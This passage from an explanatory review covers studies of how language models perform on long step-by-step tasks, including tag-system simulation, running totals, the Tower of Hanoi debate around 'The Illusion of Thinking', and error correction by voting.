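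The later theory of length generalisation described in the previous section gives no guarantee for parity, addition or copying a text with repeated symbols, which fits the transformer's low scores. It favours tasks that depend on comparing counts, and Delétang and colleagues class sorting as a counting task. Parity has remained difficult in a single pass, as Altabaa and colleagues found with small transformers in 2026. However, most later tests let the model write intermediate text, which removes the single-pass restriction that made parity hard.

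### Simulating a universal machine

Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested whether existing models can run a simple universal type of machine by writing out each step. They used tag systems, which resemble the Lag systems that Schuurmans and his co-authors ran on Gemini. At each step, a tag system reads the first symbol of a string, appends the symbols that its rules assign to that symbol, and deletes the first two symbols. It halts when fewer than two are left. In one of their examples, the rules turn B into D, E into D, and C into EEEDD:

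| Step | String | First symbol | Appended | New string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B A E E C | B | D | E E C D |
| 2 | E E C D | E | D | C D D |
| 3 | C D D | C | E E E D D | D E E E D D |

The benchmark has 100 randomly generated systems with five symbols each. A model passes if it makes no mistake before the system halts or reaches step 30. The table compares pass rates with the same models' scores on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition:

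| Model | Tag systems passed | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 92.0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 86% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 20.0% |
| o3-mini | 7% | 87.3% |

Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between pass rates on the benchmark and average scores on three reasoning tests, and they treat the benchmark as a measure of a basic ability. But they calculated the correlation from 12 models that did not include o3-mini or DeepSeek-V3, the two that fit the pattern worst. DeepSeek-R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length, did much worse than V3, possibly because long reasoning can use up the limit of 16,384 tokens per reply.

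In a further test, Gemini 2.5 Pro continued each of ten simulations until it made a mistake, which happened between steps 16 and 683. Wu and colleagues say that a model which generates text token by token must fail as the number of steps grows. Ten runs cannot establish that, and the task gets harder as it goes on. If the rules append three symbols on average and each step deletes two, the string grows by about one symbol per step. By step 500 the model would have to copy hundreds of symbols correctly to complete one step. The theory of length generalisation does not guarantee that a model can do this when there are only five different symbols.

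Gemini's performance was stable when each step deleted two to nine symbols, but it began to decline at ten and was close to zero beyond 15. Deleting 15 symbols is barely harder computationally than deleting nine, so no theorem about computational power would predict this decline.

### How errors accumulate

If each step is right with probability p, errors are independent and a single error ruins the result, then n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. This gives the 37% mentioned in the first section for 1,000 steps at 99.9% accuracy. For an even chance of getting a million steps right, p to the power 1,000,000 must equal 1/2, which requires an error rate of about ln 2 divided by a million, or 7 errors in 10 million steps.

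Gemini's 94% over 30 steps corresponds to an error rate of about 0.2% per step, ignoring the few systems that halted early. At that rate, it would have an even chance of completing about 340 steps, which is in the middle of the range observed in the longer runs.

Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. The number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

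H = ln s / ln p.

For s = 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each of these gains is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but makes the achievable task ten times longer. Progress can therefore seem to slow on short tests while it continues on long tasks.

Checking each step makes a long computation more likely to succeed, because a corrected error no longer ruins the result. Suppose a model makes an error on one step in 1,000, and a checker detects 99.9% of these errors and has the model try again. About one undetected error per million steps remains, so the same model's chance of completing a million steps correctly rises from practically zero to about 37%.

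A short program can check that a chess move is legal or a sum is correct, but not that a business plan is sensible. Asking a model to check its own work is less reliable than using such a program. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify and recalculate a running total, Gemma 3 models initially improved but filled their context windows sooner. Qwen3 models trained to reason gained almost nothing, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

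### Running totals

The formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the user names one or more words, and the model must look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

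In the first experiment, the models received one word per turn and answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

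Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, some of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect, but they made more errors as the history contained more. This is probably because models learn in training to continue a text consistently with what came before, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Errors are therefore not independent for models that answer directly, and the simple formula overestimates how well these models do on long tasks.

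Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the context. Showing ordinary models only the most recent turns also helped, but this works only when those turns contain everything the model needs.

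Sinha and colleagues then put all the words into a single request and looked for the longest list a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model could handle more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

If errors were independent, these results would mean about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate is close to its 0.2% error rate on tag systems, although the tasks have little in common. GPT-5's success rate would fall from 80% at 2,176 steps to 50% at about 6,700 steps, still far from a million.

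### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a much-debated study of reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave these models four kinds of puzzle and increased their size step by step:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one.
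- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change places by sliding forwards or jumping over one another.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It also tested o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure.

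On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight discs. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

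*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the collapse to the design of the experiments. In the most serious error, the original study counted every attempt at River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-person boat as a failure, although the puzzle has no solution under those conditions.

The reply also argued that models sometimes stop because the list of moves is too long. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs, which take 4,095 moves, but not for 13.

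This limit cannot explain a collapse at eight discs, which take only 255 moves. An earlier draft of the reply put the limit at six or seven discs, much closer to the observed collapse, because it assumed that models write out the whole list again after every move. After commenters pointed out that they do not, Lawsen argued that models stop early because they wrongly estimate how much they can write.

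Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. The result shows that these models could produce the method, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard textbook example that was probably in their training data.

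Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, but defended their main conclusion. The ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, and models typically made their first illegal move within about the first 100 moves, long before they could run out of tokens. Most models failed River Crossing with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

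Some critics had blamed the collapse on the random choice of tokens, since an unlucky choice becomes likely over a long list. Shojaee and colleagues therefore tested DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight discs. With random sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but errors could still accumulate because the most probable token can be wrong.

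A fixed error rate can produce something that looks like a sudden collapse, because each additional disc doubles the number of moves. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is:

| Discs | Moves | 1% error per move | 0.1% error | 0.01% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

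A model that gets 1% of its moves wrong would seem able to solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs but not with ten, even if it reasons the same way in both cases. Sinha and colleagues make this argument about the Apple study. They think the models know the right plan, since they follow it for many moves, but then make mistakes in carrying it out.

A constant error rate does not explain all of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with 10. Models also wrote less on larger puzzles, which a constant error rate does not explain. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, too few for accumulated slips to be the likely cause of failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. That would be a significant limit of training, because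 a general reasoner should not need many examples to solve an 11-move puzzle whose rules are in the prompt.

Their claim that models fail even when given the algorithm is weaker than it seems. The method they supplied for Checker Jumping is a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution. The Tower of Hanoi method does give the solution, but it is recursive, so a model following it has to keep track of several unfinished subtasks at once as well as the position of every disc.

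### A million moves without an error

Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes just over a million moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training for reasoning. Each call dealt with a single move. The prompt contained a strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which software inserted into the next prompt.

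Each call had a fresh, short context, so old moves and earlier mistakes could not interfere with the next move. Accuracy per move hardly changed as the number of discs grew. Among the commercial models in a preliminary test, o3-mini had the lowest error rate per move. Yet it was also among the models whose accuracy collapsed when Apple had them write out the whole solution. Difficulty with single moves therefore does not explain that collapse, though the strategy in these prompts was also easier to apply than a recursive method.

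The software corrected errors by voting. For each move, it collected independent replies until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose that each reply is right with probability p, and that all wrong replies give the same answer, which is the worst case. Every sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The sequence in which the right answer wins contains k more right votes than its mirror image, so it is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The probability that the right answer wins is therefore

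pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For 20 discs, this gives the following chances of a perfect solution:

| Required lead k | 1% error per reply | 0.1% error per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | more than 99.99% |

At an error rate of 0.1%, raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about 1,000 times longer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, which takes about three million calls in total, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

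Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one and the replies do not all fail on the same moves. In a preliminary test of 10,000 random moves, two independent runs had no errors on the same move. But the full puzzle contained some unusually difficult moves, including one that took 18 rounds of voting. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The software discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, which reduced the number of moves that several replies got wrong.

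Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped very little in their running-total task. They used Gemma 3 12B without written reasoning, and when a model regularly makes the same mistake, the wrong answer wins the vote. Voting can make a fairly reliable step extremely reliable, but it cannot give the model an ability it lacks.

Dividing the task into single moves was essential. According to the cost formula of Meyerson and colleagues, at 99% accuracy per move, asking for 1,000 moves in each call would make the whole solution more than 10,000 times as expensive as asking for one. Two long replies rarely agree on every move, so hardly any votes would count.

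The result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that errors must eventually ruin any long computation by a language model, but much weaker evidence of general intelligence. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and a program of a few lines solves the puzzle with far less computation. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could divide a task into suitable steps by itself. In most human work, such as writing a legal argument, the steps are not known in advance, and software cannot tell whether two replies agree by comparing them symbol by symbol.

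### Proved limits and observed failures

Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so the running-total task cannot test the conjectured limit on a single pass. Sinha and colleagues therefore also replaced the numbers with 2 × 2 matrices and asked for their product. Computing long products of these matrices is at least as hard as following five cups. When the entries are replaced by their remainders after division by 5, the matrices with determinant 1 form a non-solvable group of 120 elements, so by Barrington's theorem the conjectured limit applies to these products too.

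The models failed on much smaller problems than this limit rules out. Without written reasoning, they could not multiply even two matrices, which takes only eight multiplications and four additions. With it, they could multiply considerably more. This improvement agrees with the theory, but the theorem does not explain the failure on two matrices. Merrill and Sabharwal's small transformers, trained specifically to track rearrangements, fit the theory better, because the length they could handle grew with the number of layers roughly as predicted.

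The other failures have different causes, and several have disappeared under different conditions:

| Failure | Probable cause | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Parity on long inputs in one pass | Training; the problem is in TC0 | In theory, writing a running total |
| Adding more than six numbers without written reasoning | Training; the problem is in TC0 | Reasoning, up to 2,176 numbers for GPT-5 |
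| New errors caused by earlier ones | Training to continue a text plausibly | Training to reason, or hiding old answers |
| Tower of Hanoi with 8 to 12 discs | Mostly errors in execution, possibly stopping early | One move per call and voting |
| Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more discs in 64,000 tokens | Token budget | Writing a program, or many separate calls |
| River Crossing with three pairs | Unclear, perhaps few examples in training | Not shown in these studies |
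| River Crossing with six or more pairs | No solution exists | Nothing |

No model, however well trained, could solve the River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, or list every move for the 13-disc Tower of Hanoi in 64,000 tokens at ten tokens per move.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer systems complete much longer tasks on other tests, so figures such as GPT-5's 2,176 steps don't establish the limit of current models.
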